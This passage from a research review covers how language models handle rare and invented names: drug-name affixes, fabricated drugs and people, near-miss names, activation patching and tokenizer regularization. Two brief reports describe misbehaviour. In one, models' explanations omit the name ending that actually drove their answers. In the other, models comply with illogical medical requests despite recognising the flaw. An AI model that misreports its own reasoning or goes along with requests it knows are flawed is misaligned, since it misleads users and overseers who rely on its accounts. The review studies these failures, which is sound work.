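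Mo and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like pharmacological knowledge is extrapolation from the form of a name. The scores don't quite support this, because a drug that the model knows well can still have a high affix score. Suppose a model knows ampicillin well and also knows what "-cillin" means. It might give the right class a probability of 0.95 for ampicillin, 0.90 for dimicillin and 0.20 for dimiglimto. The affix score would be 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93, and ampicillin would count as affix-dependent, even though the model would have known its class without the ending. Questions about facts that the ending doesn't give, such as how long a drug stays in the body, would test whether the model knows the particular drug.

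Mo and colleagues also ran the invented drugs through the same classification. If a model relies on a drug's ending, the invented counterpart should keep the signal. In multiple choice, 58 to 70 percent of the affix-dependent drugs remained affix-dependent after the stem changed, while 74 to 82 percent of the holistic ones lost their signal. But on the open-ended questions, none of the 653 invented drugs had a reliable signal in any of the three models, even though 80 real drugs were affix-dependent for OLMo and 110 for Qwen. These results are hard to reconcile, so the open-ended categories deserve less trust.

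### Rare drugs lean more on the ending

OLMo's training text is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug's name appears in it. The counts range from zero for 37 drugs to at least a million for 28, and about a fifth of the drugs appear fewer than 100 times. Most of the studies of rare names lacked such counts.

The table shows the rank correlations between a drug's count and its scores, leaving out drugs with no signal. Asterisks mark the significant ones.

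| Score | Multiple choice (269 drugs) | Open-ended (319 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Affix | −0.21* | −0.06 |
| Stem | −0.04 | −0.22* |
| Holistic | 0.17* | 0.19* |

OLMo relied more on the whole name for more common drugs. For rarer ones, it relied more on the ending when choosing a class and more on the stem when answering a patient's question. The pattern held when Mo and colleagues controlled for how likely the model was to answer correctly with the real name. The correlations are weak, and because the three scores add up to 1, if the affix score falls as drugs get more common, at least one of the others has to rise.

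This fits the earlier evidence that models learn facts about a name mainly from how often it appears in their training text. The ending "-cillin" appears whenever any penicillin is named, so a model can learn it well even if each drug is rare. Mo and colleagues found support for this in versions of OLMo saved at different stages of training. They chose 50 affix-dependent and 50 holistic drugs and measured how much more probability each version gave a sentence like "Ampicillin is a type of antibiotic" than the same sentence with an unrelated class. The link between an ending and its class appeared earlier in training than the links that depend on a drug's full name.

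### Borrowed facts and missing explanations

When a model accepts an invented drug as real, it often describes it with information about real drugs. Mo and colleagues sampled 70 answers in which models had made this mistake and checked every claim against information about real drugs. In 31 percent of the answers, all the claims matched real drugs. Another 47 percent mixed such claims with fabricated ones, so 78.56 percent contained information from real drugs. Models often presented the invented name as an alias or brand name of an existing drug. The sample included only answers that had already accepted a false name, so these figures don't measure how often models make this mistake.

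OLMo made similar mistakes with real drugs. When asked whether antazoline treats allergic conjunctivitis, an eye condition, it described a drug that narrows blood vessels. Naphazoline works that way, but antazoline is an antihistamine and acts on the allergy directly. The ending of seliciclib led OLMo to roughly the right class, but the model credited the drug with results from MONALISA, a series of trials that tested ribociclib.

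Both drugs have high affix scores. Mo and colleagues contrast them with minocycline and zolpidem, which have high holistic scores, and describe OLMo's answers about these two as correct. The zolpidem answer is about the right drug, but it calls an extended-release version "Zolpimistine," which doesn't seem to be a real product. Four examples chosen as illustrations can't show how much more reliable whole-name knowledge is.

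Mo and colleagues then tested whether models would reveal that they were using the ending. They invented a version of each of 70 affix-dependent drugs and asked the models to explain their multiple-choice answers. The table shows how many answers gave the class that fits the ending, and how many of those mentioned the ending as a reason.

| Model | Real drugs: chose the class | Real drugs: mentioned the ending | Invented drugs: chose the class | Invented drugs: mentioned the ending |
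|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

The results for real drugs are weak evidence of hidden reasoning, since a model that knows what ampicillin is doesn't need to mention its ending. The invented drugs are a better test because the ending is the only information available. Even then, Qwen and Meditron3 rarely mentioned it, so their explanations usually left out the real basis for the answer, but OLMo mentioned it in nearly half of the cases.

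### Names without a drug ending

Models also accept names that no one designed to sound like drugs. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can spot fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues, the models mistook the names of Pokémon, characters from a video game series, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. Any resemblance between a Pokémon's name and a drug ending is accidental, so the lists probably made the names look like drugs. The patients' questions in Mo and colleagues' open-ended test may have had a similar effect, because asking whether something treats an infection implies that it is a medicine.

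In a related experiment reported by Medical Economics (2025), researchers added fictional syndromes and lab tests to clinical scenarios. Six models treated them as real in 50 to 82.7 percent of cases. A one-line caution in the prompt lowered GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 percent, which suggests that models often accept a question's premise even when they could reject it.

Earlier research tested whether models handle a drug's brand and generic names equally well, as a doctor who knows that Advil is ibuprofen should. In 2024, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in questions from two medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA, using physician-checked pairs of names. The models did worse after the swap. The researchers also found many of the test questions in public collections of training text,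 and suggested that this might be the cause. A model that has memorized a question containing "ibuprofen" may get it wrong when the name is changed to "Advil", even if it knows a lot about the drug.

Generic names carry the standardized endings and brand names mostly don't, so losing the ending may explain part of the fragility. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because swapping the names also changes how the tokenizer splits them and how familiar they are.

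*When helpfulness backfires*, a follow-up using 550 pairs of brand and generic drug names from the same dataset, found that models often comply with illogical medical requests even when they know enough to recognize the flaw. This is another reason why a model's acceptance of an invented drug doesn't prove that it judged the drug to be real.

Brand names still influence newer models. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models favored familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, following their choices would have raised the cost of the medicines substantially. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on the names of Chinese drugs when identifying their ingredients. The cue there is the everyday meaning of the words, so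 models do not guess only from standardized endings.

### Where the ending takes effect inside the model

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where OLMo and Qwen use the ending. They ran a model on a prompt about dimicillin and saved its hidden states, then ran it on the same prompt with dimiglimto instead. In the second run, they replaced the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved state from the first run. If the model then became more likely to choose the penicillin definition, the saved state must have carried information that affected the answer.

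Replacing the state had a strong effect at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10 of 32, and at the last token of the prompt, in later layers. The first of these is also where models combine the pieces of split words (detokenization). The model therefore seems to gather the information from the ending at the last token of the name and pass it to the last token of the prompt, where it writes its answer. Meditron3 showed the same pattern in multiple choice. Replacing the state at the last token of the name in layer 4 raised the probability of the matching class by 17.6 percentage points on average, while replacing the state at the first token never raised it by more than 0.4 points.

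Restoring only the stem had a much weaker effect. For affix-dependent drugs, the states from an invented drug with the right ending changed the answer about as much as those from the real drug. For holistic drugs, the states from the real name changed the answer more, so the model was using information that the ending alone doesn't provide.

Mo and colleagues used only sets of names in which the real and altered versions had the same number of tokens, so that positions were comparable, and in which the real name had a measurable signal. This left 168 sets covering 56 affixes. The results may not hold for names whose tokenization changes more when the stem or ending changes.

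They also looked for a single direction in OLMo's hidden states that controls whether the model follows the ending. A direction here is a list of numbers that researchers can add to a hidden state or subtract from it. At layer 8, adding it at one chosen strength changed the model's answer from "non-existent drug" to the class that fits the ending for 76 percent of the invented drugs it had firmly rejected. Subtracting it changed the answer the other way for 84 percent of those it had firmly accepted. A random direction had almost no effect.

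Mo and colleagues found this direction by comparing pairs of invented drugs with the same ending, where the model accepted one and rejected the other. They interpret it as the model's reliance on affixes, but the meaning of a shared ending can't explain why the model treated the two names differently. The direction may represent something more general, such as whether a name looks like a real drug. It might also affect names without a drug ending in the same way, but they tested it only on invented drugs with real endings.

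### Testing the tokenizer's role

If the tokenizer causes the shortcut, it most likely does so by making the ending a separate token, as in ampi + cillin. Drugs whose endings are separate tokens should then have higher affix scores than drugs whose endings the tokenizer breaks up.

Mo and colleagues tested this with two measures. The first is the edit distance from the tokenizer's cuts to a single ideal cut between stem and affix. The second is the token ratio, the actual number of tokens divided by the ideal number. If a tokenizer split ampicillin into amp + ic + illin, neither cut would fall at the boundary, and the ratio would be 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. They calculated the rank correlation of each measure with the affix score for OLMo, Qwen and Meditron3 on both tasks, six settings in total. After correction for the number of tests, neither measure correlated significantly with the affix score in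 any setting.

Models relied on a drug name's ending about as much when the tokenizer split it as when it kept it whole, which counts against the tokenizer as the main cause. This is what one would expect if models combine the pieces before using them. If the case for morpheme-aligned tokens were right, models should have relied more on endings that were kept whole. Mo and colleagues go further and conclude that tokenization doesn't explain the models' dependence on affixes, but this test can't establish that.

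The test only compares drugs within existing models, because no one retrained a model with a different tokenizer. The drugs also differ in how common they are and in how many other drugs share their ending, and either difference could hide an effect of the tokenizer's cuts. A modest effect would also have been hard to detect. If the test used the same 269 drugs as the frequency analysis for OLMo, a correlation would have needed to reach about 0.17 to pass the correction, which is at least as large as the weakest significant correlation with frequency.

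The two measures may also miss how consistently a tokenizer cuts the same ending across different drugs, which would be a better measure. Suppose a tokenizer cuts ampicillin, amoxicillin and every other penicillin just before "illin". A linguist would put the cut elsewhere, so the edit distance is above zero for all of them. But "illin" would then be as consistent a cue as "cillin", and the model could learn it equally well.

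The ten invented stems for each affix could be used to test, without new training, whether tokenization contributes to this shortcut. "Dimicillin" and another invented "-cillin" name share an ending and its meaning, but the tokenizer may split that ending differently after different stems. If the model follows the ending mostly when it is split as it usually is in real penicillins, the tokenizer contributes to the shortcut. Many affixes worked with some stems and not with others, and Mo and colleagues don't test whether tokenization explains why.

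The agreement across the three models is also less broad than it looks. Meditron3 is built from Qwen and uses the same tokenizer, so the test covers only two tokenizers. In multiple choice, the two related models have almost the same number of affix-dependent drugs, 206 and 204, while OLMo has 120. The similarity could come from the shared tokenizer, but Meditron3 also inherits everything Qwen learned before the medical training. On the open-ended questions, Qwen treats 36 percent of the invented drugs as real and Meditron3 treats 71 percent. Both models split every name the same way, so this difference must come from Meditron3's further training.

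## Guessing facts about people and places from their names

A surname can hint at a person's language or country, even though nobody designs surnames to carry information the way official bodies design the endings of drug names. A model can make two opposite errors with an unfamiliar name. It can infer a fact from the name's parts, for instance that someone with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. Or it can confuse the name with a familiar one and give facts about the wrong person.

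### French actors with foreign-sounding names

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) gave an early demonstration of BERT guessing from names. They had it complete sentences like "The native language of Jean Marais is" for five French-speaking actors. It correctly answered French for Marais, but wrongly answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

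The sentences came from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. Its creators had suggested that models like BERT might one day replace databases of facts. But most people with Italian-sounding names speak Italian, so a model can score well on such questions by guessing from the name. To find out how much names helped, Poerner and colleagues deleted questions from LAMA in two steps to make a harder version called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

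The first filter removed every question whose answer appears in the name of the thing it asks about, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. This deleted 12 percent of all questions, including 81 percent of those about manufacturers and 75 percent of those about what something is named after.

The next step removed questions whose answers BERT might guess from a person's name. For Jean Marais, they had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and then the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among the top three answers for either name, they deleted the question about his native language. They applied this filter to seven types of question, covering birthplace, place of death, nationality and language. It removed 63 percent of the questions about the language a person used, 58 percent of those about native language and 56 percent of those about nationality.

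The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the types of question. For the last column, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a single vector. They computed a vector for each Wikipedia article from the encyclopedia's text and links, then converted it to resemble BERT's own embeddings.

| Questions | BERT base | BERT large | BERT base, vector instead of name |
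|---|---|---|---|
| All of LAMA | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Also without revealing personal names (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

BERT base lost 9 points, almost a third of its score. Most of the loss came from answers BERT could copy out of the name. The filter for personal names lowered the score by only about 2 points on average, but it covered few types of question, and the drops within those types were larger.

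BERT may have known the answers to some of the deleted questions rather than guessed them. For example, it could have known that Marais spoke French and also associated "Jean" with French. The remaining questions don't seem harder in general, though, because the version with vectors lost only 0.9 points.

That version also answered "French" for all five actors. When BERT received both the vector and the name, it answered "Spanish" again for Sylvia Lopez. Using such a vector is much like giving each person their own token, which removes the misleading pieces. But the vector also adds information from Wikipedia that BERT may not have learned, so the experiment can't show how a token would work if the model had to learn its embedding from ordinary text.

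### Guesses that look like memories

Correct guesses can also mislead researchers who study how models store facts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and earlier research had treated as memorized. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on a shortcut, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

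To collect clearer examples, the researchers invented people and asked questions such as where they were born and which country they were citizens of. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. Llama 2 7B gave 8,414 confident answers that they could trace to a shortcut, although no facts about these people existed. Some shortcuts didn't depend on the name. For example, a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" only because "London" often follows "was born in".

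When a model recalled a memorized fact, feed-forward networks in the middle layers mattered most, as earlier research had found. When it guessed using a shortcut, the late layers at the last token of the prompt were critical.

A model can also guess a person's nationality by recalling particular people with the same name. In the method from *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), a language model lists known people with the name, their nationalities provide the first guess, and the model then suggests four more. A guess made this way depends on which people with the name are famous, so guessing from a name is sometimes hard to distinguish from confusing two people.

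### Real and invented names in one sentence

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared the associations that real and invented names trigger in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Scoring every token in the vocabulary against a hidden state translates it into words, but mostly common ones that would fit almost any text. Tuomi therefore subtracted one prompt's hidden state from that of a similar prompt and translated only the difference.

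The prompts had the form "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the". The table shows how Phi-2 continued them and which tokens stood out for each name at layer 28.

| Name | Continuation | Tokens that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Tesla | Tesla coil | Tesla, alternating, electric |
| Ludvig von Vogelkirche (invented) | first practical electric motor | Vog, von |
| Marie Curie | the elements polonium and radium | radio, Radiation, radioactive |
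| Helena Brandström (invented) | a new species of moth | Brand, M, H |

Phi-2 gave specific answers for all four people, but only the real names brought up facts. "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" is seven tokens longer than "Nikola Tesla", which could have distorted the comparison, so Tuomi repeated it with another invented name, Halvard Kessler, in prompts with the same number of tokens as those for Tesla, Curie and Newton. The real names still brought up related words, such as "gravity" for Newton, while Kessler's brought up "Kessler" and unrelated fragments like "helicop".

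The token count therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the real people are all world-famous, so the test is weak evidence about someone who appears five times in the training text. The demonstration is also small, using one small model and pairs that Tuomi chose by hand, and this kind of translation can miss facts that are present in a hidden state.

A model's confidence doesn't show which names are invented, either. Phi-2 gave a height of 3,724 metres for Mount Cook in New Zealand and about 2,800 metres for the invented Mount Silverhorn. Its next-token entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was nearly the same for both, at 2.14 and 2.36. For Silverhorn, only typical numbers such as 1100 and 1200 stood out, so Phi-2 seems to have produced a plausible mountain height without using the name.

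Names also matter less when the surrounding text determines the answer. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent difference between real and invented names in such questions. Replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

### Near-miss names

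Whether a model makes the opposite error, mistaking an unknown name for a known one, depends partly on how well it detects unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found some features in the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 models that activate almost only on known entities, and others that activate almost only on unknown ones. An unknown name that resembles a famous one could activate the features for known entities.

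Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three recent models on such names. They chose 995 widely viewed public figures and created up to four other names for each. One differed from the famous name by a single edit, one shared only the first name, one shared only the surname, and one was unrelated but matched the person's region and gender. For each name, they asked the model whether it knew of a real person with exactly that name.

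| Model | Recognized the public figure | Linked the near-miss to the public figure | Claimed to know the unrelated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 66.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 95.3% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 79.2% | 14.5% |

The near-miss figures are less alarming than they look, because the model was prompted to name any known person whose name closely resembled an unfamiliar one, so linking the two was the right response. The model's claims to know the unrelated names are more worrying, though some of these names may belong to real people, since Wang and Song screened out only those of fairly notable people.

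The models can spot the resemblance between two names, but a labelling task shows that they rarely treat the names as belonging to the same person. The models had to label a person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only what a short text said. Some texts gave no relevant information, such as one that mentioned only Sheryl Crow's walks and her vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation in 17.0 percent of these cases, and the other two models never did. GPT-5.6 Luna made this mistake about 1 percent of the time with a near-miss name, and never with a shared first name or surname.

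The unrelated names also test whether models guess from a name's parts. Because these names matched the public figure's region, a model that inferred a country from one would often have chosen the public figure's country, but none did. The models did label gender without any evidence in the text, GPT-5.6 Luna about a third of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 14 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 7 percent. Unlike BERT, these models could answer that the text didn't say, which probably explains much of the improvement.

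### Invented events and places

Models are less careful when a question assumes that something exists. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 nonexistent terms and entities, excluding personal names, by combining pieces of real ones, such as "Battle for" and "Wagner". They discarded anything that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and tested 23 models on what was left, six on the full set and the others on smaller samples.

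On a sample of invented entities, mostly events, Gemma 3 12B treated 48 percent as real when asked whether they existed. When asked where they took place, it gave an answer for 85 percent. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 9 and 28 percent. Llama 3.1 8B was the most cautious, with 7 and 4 percent, but it also tended to decline questions about real things. Larger models weren't always more cautious, as Llama 3.3 70B answered 36 percent of the questions about place.

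These results probably apply to rare names too. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of entity, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented entities correlated strongly with the rate for rare real ones (0.78), and much less with the rate for common ones (0.31).

However, the test does not distinguish between the two errors, because it mainly records whether a model declined to answer. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, which looks like an invention based on the words in the name. Jung and Gonen also found that a model may silently substitute something real. For example, it may explain the "death-inducing signaling complex" when asked about "deathinducing excitation".

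### Similar names and forgotten facts

Learning a new name can also damage a model's knowledge of similar names. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 which countries many invented places are in. Some places had realistic names made by recombining tokens from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee".

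The model learned all the new facts, whether they used realistic names or identifiers. After a million new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by 39 percentage points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar loss with realistic names, 38 to 41 points, when they replaced the countries with invented countries or random labels.

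They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with tokens from identifiers. For each kind, the table shows how similar the names were to real city names inside the model before the extra training (1 is the maximum) and how much accuracy was lost after 10,000 new facts.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Old accuracy lost |
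|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each training step changes the answers for old names as well as the new one:

change in an answer's score for an old name = (push from the new fact) × (similarity of the two names' representations)

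Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 0.10. If Bergadena's similarity to Milan is 0.7, the score of "Greece" for Milan also rises, by 0.07. The new places have random countries, so many of these changes cancel out, but the remainder grows with roughly the square root of the number of new facts. The model starts giving the wrong country for Milan once another country's score exceeds Italy's.

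This explains the order of the rows but not the size of the differences. Realistic names were about 1.6 times as similar to real cities as the identifiers were, but they caused five times as much forgetting.

Rare names may be especially vulnerable. In a separate experiment, after a model was trained on 8,000 real facts that were new to it, its accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts it had known well and by about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly only some of the time. Facts about rare names are more likely to be in the second group. These experiments don't test whether similar names interfere as much during a model's original training.

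### Where the tokenizer could matter

Guessing from a name's parts is the error most likely to depend on the tokenizer, because the tokenizer determines which parts the model receives. BERT's tokenizer splits "Marais" into "Mara" and "is". If a typical Italian ending were always the same token, a model might more easily learn to associate it with Italy. But in the drug experiments, models relied on an ending about as much when the tokenizer split it, and the same could be true of surnames.

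The tokenizer could make a model more or less likely to confuse similar names. A one-letter change can turn a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, which should help the model tell the names apart. But a model that is good at correcting typos may still treat the two names as the same. The comparison of 14 tokenizers didn't test whether the models that coped best with altered text also mix up people who have similar names.

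None of the experiments in this section trained the same model with different tokenizers. The experiment with invented places comes close, because it varied how many tokens the new names shared with real ones. But names with more shared tokens also looked more like place names, so either property could have caused the forgetting. Researchers could separate the two by teaching two copies of a model the same facts about "Bergadena", one with the usual tokens and the other with the name split into single letters. If both copies forgot as much about real cities, the tokens would matter less than the name that the model rebuilds from them.

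## Ways to make models more reliable on rare names

Each explanation for poor knowledge of rare names suggests a different fix. If the problem is that tokenizers split words in the wrong places, the fix is to split them at their morphemes. If the tokenization algorithm and vocabulary matter more, the fix is to change those, for instance by adding tokens for words that are split into many pieces. If models rebuild words from their pieces, they may only need more training on unusual pieces. And if models know little about rare names mainly because the names seldom appear in training data, changing the tokenizer won't supply the missing facts, so the model has to look them up.

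Researchers have tried all four repairs. Morphology-aware tokenizers mostly improved grammar. Researchers have mostly tested the others on translation quality, spelling or loss, with looking names up as the main exception.

### Training on varied cuts

A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, so a model never trains on any other split. In 2018, Kudo proposed subword regularization, which randomly picks one of the possible splits each time a passage comes up in training. The model might receive "Hello world" as Hell + o + world on one pass and H + ello + world on the next. The method improved translation, especially where training text was scarce.

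Kudo's method needed a Unigram tokenizer, because BPE's merge list gives only one cut per word. In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) got several cuts from BPE by skipping merges at random. At each step, their tokenizer lists the merges that the word allows, discards each one with probability p, and applies the earliest-learned merge left. It stops when none is left. In the second toy corpus, the first four merges produced al, alk, walk and ed. With p at 0.1, "walked" still becomes walk + ed about 85 percent of the time, but the model also receives cuts such as walk + e + d and w + alk + ed. After training, it receives ordinary BPE cuts.

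BPE-dropout trains a model on more short pieces as separate tokens, which ordinary BPE tends to merge into longer ones. In translation models trained with ordinary BPE, the embeddings of rare tokens formed a separate cluster, and their neighbours were often unrelated to them. For example, the nearest neighbours of "comptroll" included "icial" and "subcomm", but with BPE-dropout they included "comptroller" and "controlled".

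Models trained with BPE-dropout also translated misspelled text better. Provilkov and colleagues changed one letter in about a tenth of the words in their test sentences and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With four large training sets, BPE-dropout raised scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points on the original sentences and by 1.6 to 2.3 points on the misspelled ones. The gain on the original sentences shrank as the training set grew, from 1.5 points with 250,000 sentence pairs to 0.5 with 4 million.

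Placing similarly spelled tokens close together should help a model recognize a misspelled name. It might also make the model more likely to confuse two people with similar names. For example, learning about invented places damaged a model's knowledge of real cities with similar names. Provilkov and colleagues tested only translation, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) tested when in training to vary how words are split into tokens. They pretrained small BERT models on between 100 megabytes and about 1 gigabyte of text, in languages including English, Kiswahili and isiXhosa. Using BPE-dropout in both pretraining and fine-tuning usually gave the best results, while using it only in fine-tuning sometimes did worse than not using it at all. The benefit was largest where data was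 scarce. One task was finding names in text, which doesn't test recall of facts about them. On this task, dropout in both stages clearly helped the models pretrained on 100 megabytes and helped the others less.

Visser and colleagues checked whether varied cuts help because they sometimes fall on morpheme boundaries. On average, the random cuts matched those boundaries only slightly better than ordinary BPE cuts, and many of the best-aligned cuts came up less than 5 percent of the time. They then deliberately inserted aligned cuts during fine-tuning. Scores rose by an average of about 0.4 to 0.6 percent for models first trained without dropout, and about 0.1 percent for models first trained with it. Aligned cuts may account for part of the benefit, but these gains are very small.

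BPE-dropout can produce pieces that an existing model has no tokens for. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by cutting the text normally and then splitting a few randomly chosen tokens in two, always into pieces already in the vocabulary. By default, the program tries to split a token four times in a 40-token passage. A 50-million-parameter model trained this way quickly learned to answer questions such as which of four words has the most n's with nearly perfect accuracy, while normally trained models did much worse. The method didn't lower scores on general language tests. It also works on a model that has already been trained. After 30,000 normal training steps, 2,000 more with StochasTok were enough to teach a model the same skill.

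StochasTok also seems to improve detokenization. When Sims and colleagues tokenized the same word in different ways, the StochasTok model's hidden states for the different versions grew more alike from layer to layer, which didn't happen in the normally trained model. They also tokenized the prompt "The chef sighed and put the" in six ways. The StochasTok model continued with "dish on the table" five times, while the normally trained model's continuations varied and included "au, and then he turned".

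Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested the idea on a released 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the same kind of spelling questions. With normal training, it answered 94.0 percent correctly when the questions were tokenized normally, but its score fell by 29.8 points when they were split at random. After fine-tuning with a high rate of StochasTok splits, it scored 94.8 percent with normal tokenization and lost only 0.5 points with random splits. Spelling questions exaggerate the problem, though. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model without this training lost between 1.9 and 7.4 points on six general multiple-choice tests when the questions were split at random.

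Neither study covered rare entities. A model also receives user text in its standard tokenization, so this kind of robustness matters for names mainly when they contain a typo or unusual formatting.

One exception is a prompt that stops in the middle of a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, found that this happens even when the prompt ends with a complete word, especially in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Depending on the tokenizer, 14 to 25 percent of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. They didn't test names specifically, but a prompt that ends with a Chinese name could also cut a token short, and the model may then treat the correct next character as very unlikely. When prompts cut a token short, models became 60 to 95 percent less accurate at finishing a copied sentence, and larger models did no better. A program that considers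 every token sequence that could cover the prompt, including those that run past its end, restored perfect copying without training.

### Adding tokens for heavily split words

Developers can also add tokens to a trained model, a method called vocabulary expansion. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for languages that tokenizers split into very small pieces. Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same content in English, although the character counts are similar.

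The usual way to add tokens for a new language is to continue the BPE merges on text in that language, which chooses new tokens by frequency. Mehta and colleagues' method, FragMend, instead looks for strings that the model already rebuilds internally. It extends Kaplan, Oren and colleagues' repetition test from split words to parts of words. If the model writes out the right string from any layer, the string can become a token. In one example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into L + ay + la, and the model forms "Lay" in the first layer and "Layla" in the fifth.

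FragMend then creates a starting embedding for each new token by taking the hidden state from the earliest layer where the test succeeded and converting it with a mapping fitted to the existing vocabulary. The token therefore starts with what the model already computes for that string, which should help when a rare word has little text to learn from. A short round of training then adjusts only the embeddings.

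With only 1,000 training passages, FragMend added two to three times as many tokens to the vocabulary as a version limited to whole words, and it needed fewer tokens to encode the same text in every language tested. Its accuracy was usually only slightly lower than the whole-word version's. Leaving out strings shorter than three characters raised accuracy on a reading test from 55.0 to 68.2 percent in Gujarati and from 49.0 to 62.5 percent in Odia. The method did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic, presumably because the model has learned to rebuild few of their words.

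That last result suggests a problem for rare names, because FragMend can add only strings that the model can already rebuild. A name that appeared five times in training would probably not qualify, and names that do qualify need the help least. Mehta and colleagues tested topic classification, reading comprehension and loss, but not facts about entities. The closest test on facts is still Poerner and colleagues' use of a single vector for each name, which helped BERT but also gave it information from Wikipedia.

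### Learning the cuts or dropping the tokenizer

Instead of choosing cuts in advance, a builder can let the model learn them. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, built two such models for BabyLM, a contest in training models on limited amounts of text. They read text as characters and calculate a word's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to cut it. Suppose a model gives the possible cuts of "cats" these invented probabilities, with all other cuts close to zero:

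- cats: 0.004
- cat + s: 0.020 × 0.30 = 0.006
- c + ats: 0.010 × 0.10 = 0.001

The word's total probability is 0.011. Training raises this total, mostly by adjusting the split cat + s, which contributes the most to it. A small network inside the model can spell out any piece letter by letter, so the model can also give a probability to a name it has never seen.

Meyer compared these models with GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and DeBERTa, which, like BERT, fills in hidden ones. The table shows average scores on the contest's language tests without further training, and then after fine-tuning on separate tasks.

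| Model | 100 million words, no fine-tuning | 100 million words, fine-tuned | 10 million words, no fine-tuning | 10 million words, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fixed cuts | 50.58 | 67.75 | 46.52 | 63.81 |
| GPT-2, learned cuts | 50.79 | 67.13 | 47.17 | 66.56 |
| DeBERTa, fixed cuts | 49.40 | 70.93 | 46.64 | 63.07 |
| DeBERTa, learned cuts | 53.74 | 70.37 | 46.52 | 63.94 |

Random guessing would score 42.92 without fine-tuning. The clearest gain, 4.3 points for DeBERTa trained on 100 million words, disappeared after fine-tuning, and that model took about five times as many GPU hours to train as the one with fixed cuts. The entity tracking test checks whether a model can follow objects through a text, not whether it knows about rare entities.

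The cuts moved toward morpheme boundaries during training, but they still matched those boundaries less well than Morfessor's cuts did. Some looked like mistakes, such as jumpi + ng. The match was poorer partly because Meyer's models can't use pieces longer than five characters, so they had to cut words like "kitchen". Even so, these results only weakly support the view that morphemes are the best units for a model to learn from.

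Byte-level models don't use a vocabulary of word pieces. Sims and colleagues note that these models handle unusual words and typos naturally but have to process much longer sequences. Grouping bytes into patches, for instance, can shorten the sequences, but the models still need more computing power than ones with ordinary tokens.

Earlier experiments suggest that having models read smaller units doesn't solve the problem of rare words. The byte-level ByT5 tokenizer did not stand out for robustness in the comparison of 14 tokenizers. In *LongTail-Swap*, reading single characters helped models with the grammar of rare words but not with their meaning.

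### Looking the name up

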